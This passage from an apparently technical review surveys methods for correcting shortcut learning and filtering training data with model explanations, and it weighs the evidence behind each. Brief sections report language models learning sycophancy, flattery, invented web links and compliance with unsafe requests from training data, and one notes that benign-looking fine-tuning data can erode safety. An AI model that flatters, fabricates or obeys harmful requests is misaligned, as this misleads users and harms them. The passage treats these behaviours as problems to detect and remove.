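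The projective form takes less compute, but it cannot add new features to the network. A network that has learned little besides the marker will have few features left to predict from. The augmentative form lets the network learn other features, though in the test by Pahde and colleagues it greatly improved one network and hardly helped another. Both forms depend on an accurate direction. If **h** points partly toward a real sign of disease, the projective form will suppress that sign along with the artifact.

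### Generating images that expose the cue

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the method of Bender and colleagues, doesn't require the developer to know the cue beforehand. A counterfactual is a version of an image with just enough changes to flip the classifier's answer. The method works as follows:

1. A generative model produces a counterfactual for each training image.
2. A teacher, which can be a person or a program, compares the two images and decides whether the property named by the label has really changed.
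3. If it has not, the classifier changed its answer for a bad reason. The counterfactual joins the training data with the original label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process repeats.

For example, a classifier might learn to recognize blond hair from photographs in which almost all blond people are women. When the generative model is asked to change a picture of a blond woman so that the classifier calls it "not blond", it may produce a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the image is added to the training data with the label "blond". This reveals that the classifier uses gender as a shortcut and adds an example of a blond man, of which the data had very few.

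The researchers tested the method on five datasets. In four of them, they used 1,000 images and set the correlation between cue and label to 0.96. The fifth contains 1,507 microscope images of rat ovarian follicles, which the classifier must sort into "primordial" and "growing". The correct criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles are usually larger, and size alone gives the right answer for 82 percent of the images. As with the letter "L" in the hand X-rays, an attribution map would not show that size mattered. The counterfactuals revealed this shortcut because they showed follicles changing in size.

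The table gives average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of label and cue. It includes the projective form of Class Artifact Compensation for comparison.

| Task (shortcut cue) | No correction | Projective compensation | Counterfactual knowledge distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (copyright tag) | 51.3 | 65.9 | 79.6 |
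| Blond hair (sex) | 72.7 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue images (hospital) | 55.3 | 72.1 | 78.7 |
| Follicle type (size) | 65.9 | 76.6 | 83.9 |

The method's gains are large, and no other method in the comparison did better on any task except the tissue images, where a penalty method reached 81.3. Random changes from the same kind of generative model, made without regard to the classifier, brought no improvement on three of the five tasks. The method still worked when the correlation was perfect and the rare groups were empty.

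However, the teacher in most of these experiments was a second network trained on an extended dataset without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such a network would have little need to correct the first one. A human teacher also improved accuracy on the squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so the benefit depends on correct answers. The classifier also improved when the training data had no artificial correlation at all. Bender and colleagues think the method removed other, unknown shortcuts, but the classifier may simply have acquired some of the second network's ability.

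The generative model matters as much as the teacher, because the teacher cannot correct for a cue that the generator misses. With three other methods of generating counterfactuals, accuracy on the tissue images stayed at 55.3 percent or fell below it. On the squares, two of the three methods brought no gain.

Developers also need to know when to stop. Validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images, so a classifier that still uses the shortcut can have higher validation accuracy than one that doesn't. Bender and colleagues instead measure feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals for validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes. The teacher has to do more work, but a classifier scores higher when its answers change for the right reason.

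Follicles grow as they develop, so whether using size to classify them counts as a shortcut is partly a matter of judgment. Average group accuracy gives small growing follicles (7.8 percent of the dataset) the same weight as small primordial ones (51.5 percent), so a correction can raise this measure while lowering accuracy on a typical batch. That may be worthwhile if a chemical under test could change the size of the follicles, but not if size is equally informative wherever the laboratory uses the classifier.

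### Cleaning the dataset itself

A correction inside one network has to be repeated for the next one, whereas a clean dataset can serve every later model. To clean a dataset, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, break each image into patterns and subtract those that make up the artifact. The patterns come from a dictionary, which may consist of learned strokes, mathematical shapes or measured reference signals. Each image **x** becomes a weighted sum of patterns **d**_j, with the weights α_j chosen to minimize

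½‖**x** − Σ_j α_j**d**_j‖² + λ Σ_j |α_j|

The first term keeps the sum close to the image, and the second sets most of the weights to zero. Whatever the patterns fail to capture stays in a remainder **d**₀, so that **x** = Σ_j α_j**d**_j + **d**₀ exactly. An attribution method can then score patterns instead of pixels. The simplest way is to subtract one pattern and measure the change in the classifier's output:

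R_j = f(**x**) − f(**x** − α_j**d**_j)

In the main test, which used LRP for the scores, the researchers took 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and added a watermark to every image of a 6 in the training data. They learned a dictionary of 400 patterns from these contaminated images, ranked the patterns by how much of their relevance fell on the watermark, subtracted the highest-ranked ones from the training images, and trained again. The watermark appeared in 20 percent of the test images, regardless of the digit. The table compares the accuracy with that of a reference network that received watermark-free images. It also shows how much the researchers had to remove for the best result, and how many pixels they had to remove with ordinary LRP maps.

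| Watermark | Gap to the clean-data reference (percentage points) | Patterns removed (%) | Pixels removed with LRP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 0.7 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Dotted line, varying position | 0.0 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| Signature in the corner | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5.7 |

Removing pixels left sharp edges and gray areas, while removing patterns left images that looked much like ordinary digits. This difference matters because a classifier can learn to use a visible edit as a new shortcut, as with the smudge in the X-rays.

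These near-perfect results come from favorable conditions. The researchers used a mask marking the watermark's exact position instead of relying on a person's judgment. A developer with such a mask could also paste the watermark into the other digits, a simpler correction that the comparison leaves out. The figures also describe the best point on a curve of test accuracy, which a developer would not see when deciding how many patterns to remove. Finally, the main text describes training a network from scratch, but the supplement describes fine-tuning the contaminated one. If the supplement is right, the experiment did not test the method's main advantage, that new networks trained on the cleaned data would never learn the shortcut.

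### Augmenting text with attribution scores

Developers of text classifiers also use attributions to create more training data when labeled examples are scarce. Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI*, did this for hate speech in six languages and sentiment in four. They used Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, to rank the words in each text by importance to the classifier, and replaced up to 30 percent of the words, starting with the least important. Both versions of their method translate a word into English, change it and translate the result back. One looks up a synonym, and the other uses a language model to paraphrase the word.

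Synonyms raised accuracy by 3.7 to 9.5 percentage points across the languages and the two language models that the researchers trained as classifiers, while paraphrasing raised it by 2.3 to 6.5 points. With synonyms, one of the models, XLM-R, improved on Amharic texts from 86.5 to 93.1 percent for hate speech and from 80.3 to 88.4 percent for sentiment. The paper's abstract attributes the sentiment gain to paraphrasing, but its tables show that it came from synonyms.

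The most informative baseline replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms, because it differs from the guided version only in which words are replaced. For hate speech in Amharic, random replacement reached 87.2 percent, 5.9 points below the guided version. This suggests that the attributions helped. However, if accuracy does not improve enough, Mersha and colleagues adjust the translation tool, the paraphrasing model or the attribution method and try again. They describe no separate validation set for these decisions, so some of the gain may come from repeated attempts on the test data.

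This kind of augmentation does not correct shortcuts and could strengthen them, because Mersha and colleagues keep the words that the classifier relies on and change the rest. If a hate speech classifier relies on the name of a religious group, every augmented copy of a text will contain that name and have the same label. CAIPI instead changes the words that the classifier wrongly relies on.

*An Interpretability-Guided Framework for Responsible Synthetic Data Generation in Emotional Text* (2025) gives a text generator example posts and keywords selected by the attribution method SHAP. With enough real posts to start from, the synthetic texts were as useful for training as additional real ones, and clearly more useful than texts generated without the keywords. However, they had a poorer vocabulary and fewer personal expressions than real posts.

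### The texture-bias case

A successful correction doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was right. The best-known case in image classification began in 2019, when Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that image networks recognize objects mainly by texture, while people rely on shape.

Their evidence came from cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images from 16 categories with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the textures of another. They then counted how often people and networks chose the category of the shape or the category of the texture:

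shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of about 96 percent, compared with 22 percent for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet photographs.

When a classifier uses texture as a shortcut, a developer can randomize the texture in its training images. The team repainted each training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept its label, so that texture no longer identified the object. A ResNet-50 trained only on these stylized images had a shape bias of 81 percent. The team also trained a network on both stylized and original photographs and tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog. Its error was 69.3, compared with 76.7 for a network trained only on the originals, on a scale where AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. Its accuracy on undamaged photographs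 was slightly lower, at 74.6 percent compared with 76.1 percent.

These results suggested that stylized images made the network robust by making it use shape, but one of the team's own figures fits this explanation poorly. The network trained only on stylized images had the 81 percent shape bias, yet its error on damaged photographs was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's. This does not settle the question, because that network was also much less accurate on undamaged photographs, at 60.2 percent, and a generally weaker network makes more errors on damaged images too.

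In 2021, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested whether shape bias causes robustness in their paper *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained networks on different combinations of photographs, edge information and stylized images. Edges convey outlines with little texture, so training on them also increases shape bias. If shape bias caused the robustness, networks with more of it should have been more robust however they acquired it, but the researchers found no clear correlation between the two. Stylization was essential for high robustness, and they concluded that the variety of styles produced the gain and that the stronger shape bias was a by-product.

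*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) goes further and questions whether the original bias exists as described. A cue-conflict image forces a choice between shape and texture, so a network may follow texture there and still depend heavily on shape in ordinary photographs, where the two cues agree. The shape-bias formula also leaves out answers that match neither cue. A network that gives 22 shape answers and 78 texture answers out of 100 therefore has about the same shape bias, 22 percent, as one that gives 2 shape answers, 7 texture answers and 91 others.

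Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape, texture and color separately and measured how much the performance of networks and people dropped. They found that the networks relied mostly on local shape, the form of small parts of an object, and not on texture. However, models for medical images relied more on color, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A developer who stylizes medical images to reduce texture bias could therefore be correcting a problem that their model does not have.

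Training on stylized images still improved performance on damaged photographs. But it changed several things at once, including the variety of the images, so the improvement doesn't prove that texture bias was the problem. The wrong explanation can mislead developers later, for example into training the next model on outlines to increase its shape bias and expecting it to become more robust.

A control run can separate the possible causes of an improvement. In the X-ray example, the developer could train another classifier with a random patch of the same size, instead of the marker, added to the same 400 negative copies. If that classifier improves just as much on images from a new hospital, the gain comes from more varied images rather than from breaking the link between the marker and the disease.

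## Choosing training data for language models from their internal features

Developers of language models usually have far more training text than they can read, so editing individual examples, as with the X-rays, is rarely practical. They can instead use the model's internal features to decide which examples to keep. Most of this work concerns fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions rather than just continue text.

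### How a feature becomes a filter

A filter needs one number for every candidate example. The number can come from a feature found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or from a direction that a researcher computes by contrasting two sets of texts. The procedure is then the same:

1. Run each candidate example through the model and record the feature's activation at a chosen position, or its average over the answer.
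2. Rank the examples by this number.
3. Keep the top of the ranking if the feature helps with the task, or drop it if the feature stands for something unwanted.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the selected examples, and other copies on equally large sets chosen at random and by standard methods.
5. Compare the copies on test data that played no part in choosing the feature.

The random set matters because many selection methods are hardly better than random choice when the dataset is large, according to evidence cited in *From Insight to Action* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

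### Keeping examples that activate a useful feature

Shi and colleagues developed a method called interpretability-guided data selection. They first look for SAE features that are active on most examples of a task, for instance on at least 80 percent of a set of math problems. Fewer than one feature in a thousand passes this step. Many that pass respond to general properties of language, so the researchers test each one by doubling its contribution to the model's activation and measuring how much the average task score changes. Doubling the contribution of the best math feature in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's accuracy by 12 points.

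The researchers score a candidate example by summing the activations of the best features at one position, such as the last token of the prompt. By default they use only the best feature. When they measure at the end of the prompt, the score depends only on the question, because the model has not yet processed the answer. A correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem would then get the same score.

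The researchers kept the top half of the examples for three tasks and fine-tuned three models. The pools contained 93,700 math problems, 12,500 dialogues with summaries, and 10,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The math score is the percentage of problems the model solves in at least one of eight attempts. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference summary, and COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality. The table also shows the best result among three standard selection methods, which favor low-loss examples, examples with hard-to-follow instructions, or a varied set.

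| Task | Model | All data | Random half | Best standard method | Half chosen by feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Gemma-2-2B | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
| Math | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 40.8 | 37.2 | 45.8 |
| Math | Qwen3-8B | 60.8 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 61.1 |
| Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Gemma-2-2B | 0.450 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.452 |
| Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.260 | 0.254 | 0.258 | 0.261 |
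| Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Qwen3-8B | 0.489 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.490 |
| Translation (COMET) | Gemma-2-2B | 65.93 | 62.92 | 64.19 | 68.14 |
| Translation (COMET) | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.68 | 70.78 | 76.82 | 78.45 |
| Translation (COMET) | Qwen3-8B | 82.71 | 82.61 | 82.69 | 83.07 |

The feature-based half did best in all nine rows and beat the random half by a wide margin in several. The paper's headline gain of 17.4 percent over training on all the data is a relative figure for one row, where accuracy rose by 5.6 points. In the other eight rows, the gain was between 0.2 and 3.4 percent. The math test has 500 problems, so the 0.8-point advantage for Llama-3.1-8B amounts to four problems, and the table has no error bars. The saving in training data is better supported than the claim that half the data is better than all of it.

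When the researchers skipped the intervention step and scored examples with all the frequently active features, Gemma's math accuracy fell from 37.8 to 33.0. Accuracy also varied with the number of features, from 37.2 with three to 31.8 with five, which was slightly lower than training on all the data. These are test-set scores, so a developer should use separate data to choose the number of features.

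The same math feature ranked first in searches using three different collections of problems, so the result was not a quirk of one collection. All three searches used the same SAEs, however, so they don't show whether separately trained SAEs would give the same result. The feature may also have more to do with stating a result than with working one out, because amplifying it made words such as "answer" and "final" more frequent. A model that learns to finish with a clear answer could score higher without reasoning better.

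### Keeping a varied set

Selecting the examples that most activate one feature can produce a narrow dataset. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features to select for variety instead. Its greedy algorithm goes through the instructions from longest to shortest and keeps one only if it activates a feature that no selected example has activated. If the selected examples cover features 1, 2 and 3, the algorithm skips an example with features 2 and 3 and keeps one with features 3 and 4. When it runs out of instructions, it clears the list of covered features and starts again. A second version keeps an example if it activates less than 80 percent of the features covered so far.

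The team fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on examples from WizardLM, a set of 70,000 instructions with answers, and measured the share of verifiable instructions the model followed, such as using a given word at least three times. When trained on the whole set, the model followed 52.0 percent of them.

| Selection method | 1,000 examples | 3,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, greedy | 40.1 | 51.0 | 48.2 |
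| SAE features, similarity limit | 41.3 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
| Tags for the user's intention | 41.1 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Longest instructions | 38.6 | 45.1 | 47.7 |

Training on 3,000 examples chosen by the greedy version nearly matched training on all 70,000. Yang and colleagues attribute this result to the similarity version in their text, but their table lists it under the greedy one. The advantage almost disappeared at 5,000 examples, where the models made only 5 passes over the data instead of 15, so the results for the two sizes are not directly comparable.

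The comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen set, so the longest-instructions method is the most useful baseline. Both SAE algorithms start with the longest instructions, and longer texts activate more features (correlation 0.92). On a second dataset, Alpaca, the greedy algorithm scored 43.7 percent with 3,000 examples, and the longest instructions scored 43.3 percent. Some of the benefit may therefore come from length, which a developer can measure without an SAE.

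Researchers can also use features to order training data. In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) used them to choose, order and group math problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. The average accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rose by 3.1 percent, and the model reached a target accuracy in 42 percent fewer training steps.

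### Persona vectors

Filtering training data can also keep unwanted traits out of a model. In *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues represent a character trait as a direction in the model's activations. Examples of such traits are sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. They compute the direction **v** by averaging the activations for answers that show the trait and subtracting the average for answers that do not.

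Using the direction also requires choosing a layer. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes adding the candidate direction to the activations at each layer in turn and picking the layer where this changes the model's answers most while the text stays coherent.

If a training example has the average activation **a**(**x**), its projection onto the direction **v** is **v**ᵀ**a**(**x**) / ‖**v**‖. A high value means that the answer resembles those with the trait. Before any training run, a developer can average the projections over a dataset to predict how fine-tuning will shift the model, and reject the dataset if the predicted shift is unwanted. The developer can also rank the examples and remove those with the highest projections. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found strong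 correlations between the projections of the training data and the change in behavior after fine-tuning.

Such a filter is most useful for examples that look harmless. *DataShield* (2026) ranks ordinary instruction data using an activation direction for compliance. It subtracts the activation at the last token of the prompt from the average activation over the answer, so that the score reflects the answer and not just the question's topic. Fine-tuning two models on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples made them much easier to attack with harmful requests, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked preserved their safety. A filter that searches for harmful content would probably miss many of the damaging examples because they look benign.

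A high projection does not prove that a trait will emerge. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 models, each fine-tuned toward a different trait. About half the length of every shift lay along one shared direction, and opposite kinds of behavior did not correspond to opposite directions. A developer who monitors a trait during fine-tuning should therefore compare the shift with that of a model fine-tuned on neutral data.

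### Removing the examples and retraining

Xiao and Aranguri tested whether a similar method finds the examples that cause a behavior. They studied OLMo 2, a language model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. After an earlier round of fine-tuning, its developers trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each DPO example has a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer, and training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

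They used clustering to find behaviors instead of choosing one in advance. For each user prompt, they subtracted the activations for the answer before DPO from those for the answer after DPO. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. They computed both sets of differences on the pre-DPO model to make them comparable, then clustered them by the angle between them. Some clusters reflected harmless habits, such as putting titles in bold. Another linked harmful requests that the model had begun to obey with training pairs in which the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused.

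The model refused many of these requests on their own but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The researchers averaged the activation differences for 150 prompts of this kind into one vector and ranked all 378,341 training pairs by their similarity to it. They then removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO stage. The table gives the percentage of answers to 120 other prompts that were harmful, which was 7.6 percent when no pairs were removed.

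| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs removed | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | – |
| Activation vector | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | $30 |
| Gradient similarity | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | $320 |
| Toxicity rated by a language model | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | $500 |

The activation vector cost the least and gave the lowest rate, but it reached that rate only after 8 percent of the dataset was removed. With 3,000 removals, both alternatives did better, so a developer who wants to remove as few examples as possible would benefit from paying for the toxicity ratings. The random rows vary by 1.5 points, which suggests that retraining alone changes the result noticeably. This variation is larger than the 0.7-point difference between the vector and the toxicity ratings at 30,000 removals.

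Removing the pairs did not reduce the model's scores in math or instruction following. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs lowered the harmful rate further, to 1.7 percent, but math accuracy fell from 72.5 to 68.2 percent. Swapping the answers in random pairs reduced math accuracy by almost as much, so the loss came from reversing so many preferences, not from which pairs were chosen.

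### Predicting what a preference dataset teaches

Xiao and Aranguri needed a trained model to find the behavior, but Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for problems before DPO by comparing SAE features in accepted and rejected answers. They grouped features that tend to be active together, and grouped the training pairs by the concepts in both answers. For each group of pairs, they measured how much more often a group of features appeared in the accepted answers than in the rejected ones, then subtracted the same figure for the rest of the dataset. This subtraction matters because accepted answers may activate more features throughout the dataset just by being longer. They kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

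They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the dataset, Dolci, and compared the predictions with how its answers changed. The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation for features across the whole dataset, and 58 percent for behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt. Many of those prompts make up only about 0.1 percent of the data. The analysis also revealed pairs that rewarded obeying unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe.

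Finding a behavior in the data was easier than preventing the model from learning it. The team targeted four behaviors that occurred with particular prompts, including flattery in answers about physics and invented web links in answers on sensitive topics. They tried several methods for each behavior, but even with the best ones, only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Removing examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data didn't stop DPO from strengthening that behavior somewhat. The team found many more such examples in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage. The model had probably already learned the behavior from them, so filtering only the last dataset may be too late, since related examples could strengthen the behavior again.

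Filters can also remove too much. When Bhalla and colleagues used probes to filter out one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model used less of the other kinds too. Filters based on SAE features were more selective but removed less formatting overall, perhaps because an SAE has separate features for bold text in different contexts and the filter used only some of them. The same directions can steer the model or adjust its reward during fine-tuning, without removing any data.

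### Patterning

The methods so far start from existing data and determine what the model will learn from them. Patterning starts from the internal structure that a developer wants and calculates a change in the data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe the model's structure by a list of measurements μ and the training data by a list of weights h, one for each example. For small changes, the two are related by

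dμ = χ dh

Each entry of the matrix χ, called a susceptibility, is the change in one measurement when one example gets slightly more weight. To produce a chosen change in the measurements, the developer inverts the relation:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect. Suppose there is one measurement and two examples, with susceptibilities 2 and 1. To raise the measurement by 5, the equation increases the first weight by 2 and the second by 1, since 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. More of the change goes to the example with the greater effect.

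The first experiment used a language model with 3 million parameters and targeted its induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" has appeared in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "cat" after the next "the". The researchers used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely connected to the circuit and multiplied their weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models for each setting. With a multiplier of 0, the circuit hardly formed. With 2 or 4, it formed earlier and became stronger. This confirms that the calculation correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but most of the selected tokens were repetitions, which a developer could have guessed from the circuit's function.

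The right change to the data was much harder to guess in the second experiment. Small networks learned to decide whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. The usual remedy for a shortcut like counting would be to add the missing sequences as counterexamples. Wang and Murfet instead changed which rule the networks learned by adding only sequences that both rules label the same way.

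Their calculation relies on the local learning coefficient λ, which is low when many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. In the theory they use, if two solutions A and B fit *n* training examples equally well, then

log(probability of A / probability of B) ≈ (λ_B − λ_A) log *n*

so training should favor the solution with the lower coefficient. This assumes that ordinary training behaves like Bayesian inference, which remains a hypothesis. The researchers looked for sequences that would raise the coefficient of one rule much more than that of the other. One type, "almost nested", is a correct sequence followed by two extra closing parentheses, such as "(())))". Another, "almost equal", has two extra parentheses of either kind and closes more than it opens for much of its length.

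The researchers trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on the sequences left out of training. A network scores near 1 on this test if it checks nesting and near 0 if it counts. The average score was 0.31 with the original data. When "almost nested" sequences were added, all 100 networks learned to count, and the average fell to 0.004. Adding "almost equal" sequences raised the average to 0.50.

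The second change worked for a different reason than the researchers intended. They expected the added sequences to raise the coefficient for counting, but the coefficient fell for both rules, more so for nesting. The equation is exact only for very small changes in the data, and they had made a large one. They also measured the susceptibilities on networks that had already learned each rule, so a developer could not start this way to teach a language model a structure that no existing model has.

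### Plans and use in production

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, sets out the most ambitious plan, which is to break down what a model would learn from each example, describe the parts in words, and let a developer choose which to keep. For example, a model trained on math solutions written in the style of a pirate would learn the math but not the style. Goodfire says that current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviors. The company has a commercial interest in this approach, and its researchers contributed to both of the preference-data studies above, so replication by other groups would be valuable.

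The plan could conflict with using interpretability to test finished models. Goodfire acknowledges that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses this use in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. If developers have already used a direction to select the training data, a low score on that direction is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Goodfire suggests using different techniques for training and testing.

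The work on OLMo 2 is the closest of these experiments to production, because the faulty preference pairs came from the model's real training data. However, Xiao and Aranguri corrected the data and retrained the model as a test, after its release. Yang and colleagues work at Meta, and some of Shi's team work at Alibaba, but both papers report experiments, not the training of a released model. Yang and colleagues mention a selection method that developers of large models have adopted. The technical reports for Llama 3 and Qwen2 describe using intention tags to select varied data. These tags come from the text of the instructions and require no access to a model's internal features.

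## Training on the explanation itself: penalties and rewards

Developers can put the explanation into the training objective instead of filtering the data before training. For an image classifier, this usually means adding a penalty for relying on pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. For a language model, it can mean adding a reward based on the output of a probe on the model's activations. In both cases, training changes the model until the explanation looks right, so developers need separate evidence that the behavior has improved.

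### Penalizing the gradient

The standard form of the explanation penalty comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their explanation is the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input value changed slightly. A person records the irrelevant inputs in a mask A, where A_nd is 1 if input *d* should not matter for example *n*, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

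L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the ordinary error, where y_nk is 1 for the correct class and ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class *k*. The second term squares the gradient wherever the mask is 1, and λ₁ sets its weight. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small. Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs but don't try to enlarge those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

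We can work through an example by hand using a model with two inputs, where x₁ is the cloudiness of the lung in an X-ray and x₂ is the presence of the metal letter. The model computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts pneumonia with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The sum of the log probabilities over the two classes is log p + log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to z is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, so its derivative with respect to x₂ is w₂(1 − 2p). The table compares two models on a sick patient with x₁ = x₂ = 1. The mask covers only the letter, λ₁ is 0.015, and λ₂ is zero.

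| Quantity | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score z | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of pneumonia p | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Ordinary error, −log p | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Gradient for the letter, w₂(1 − 2p) | −1.81 | 0 |
| Squared gradient | 3.28 | 0 |
| Total loss | 0.098 | 0.049 |

Both models give the same answer, so their ordinary error is the same. The penalty doubles the loss of the model that uses the letter, so training will move its weights toward the other model's. But the penalty vanishes when p is 0.5, however large w₂ is, because the factor 1 − 2p is zero. In a two-class model, the penalty therefore works mainly through examples on which the model is confident.

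Choosing λ₁ by validation accuracy can favor a network that relies on the shortcut, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary error, as in the table. They used 1,000 in most of their experiments and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. If λ₁ is far too high, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

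They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a gray patch in one corner. As in the clothing experiment of Teso and Kersting, the patch's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network scored 96 percent on ordinary digits and 55 percent on digits with random patches. When masks marked the patches for the penalty, the network returned to its ordinary accuracy. In another experiment, two rules gave the same label for every training image, and the penalty made the network switch from one rule to the other. This took masks for about 1,000 images, 5 percent of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some masked images.

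The team also proposed a version for developers who don't know which inputs are irrelevant. It trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains a new network with that mask. Each round produces a network that relies on different inputs, and an expert chooses among them. On the digits, one extra round was enough to restore ordinary accuracy, though some networks in later rounds relied on the patches again.

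Masks suit cues that occupy a separate region of the image. They don't help with the rat follicles, because a follicle's size and its cell layers occupy the same pixels.

### Penalizing contributions

A gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, which is not the same as how much a cue contributes to the answer. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalize the contribution itself. They use contextual decomposition, which splits the model's score into the part β that comes from a chosen group of inputs and the part γ that comes from everything else. For the first model in the table above, the score of 3 splits into β = 2 for the letter and γ = 1 for the lung. In a deep network, the method carries the two parts forward separately through every layer. After rescaling the scores, the loss becomes

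L = ordinary error + λ Σ_i Σ_S |β(x_i,S) − target_i,S|

where S is a group of inputs in image *i*. For a cue that should not matter, the target is zero.

Training with contextual decomposition takes fewer computing resources than training with a gradient penalty. A gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, and even the simplest version more than doubles the memory that training needs. Contextual decomposition uses only the forward pass, so it adds little memory, and developers can freeze the early layers and retrain the rest. The method can also express rules about combinations of inputs. For example, a developer can set the target for each individual pixel to zero, so that the network has to use shapes instead of pixel color.

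The main test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images contained a colored patch and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could use the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. The team found the patches with a program that looked for regions whose color differed from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This saved them from marking thousands of images by hand, but on darker skin the program could mark the skin itself as irrelevant. They retrained the last layers of VGG-16 three times with each method, and the table gives the average AUC.

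| Training method | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| No penalty, images with patches left out of training | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The new penalty did best, but only by 0.01 over leaving out the images with patches, which needs no explanation method during training. The gradient penalty did much worse than no penalty. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalizing gradients hinders the learning of relevant features, but memory limits forced them to use small batches and a low learning rate for that method, and they could not search for better settings. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a gradient penalty is hard to apply to a large network than that the idea is wrong.

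The test is also a weak measure of robustness. Even the network that never saw a patch in training scored higher on the full test set than on the images without patches, so lesions with patches were probably easy to classify for other reasons. A harder test would put patches on malignant lesions, as Pahde and colleagues did with inserted band-aids, but neither test set contains such images.

### Learning the mask

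Masks made by hand are expensive, and masks made by a rule can be wrong. ALIGN, the method of Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, trains a second network to draw them. This network, the masker, gives every pixel a value M between 0 and 1. It tries to bring the following difference close to 1:

f_y(**x** ⊙ M) − f_y(**x** ⊙ (1 − M))

Here f_y is the classifier's probability for the correct class, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the selected region and 0.2 for the rest of the image, the difference is 0.7 and the masker's error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Two more terms keep the mask small and smooth.

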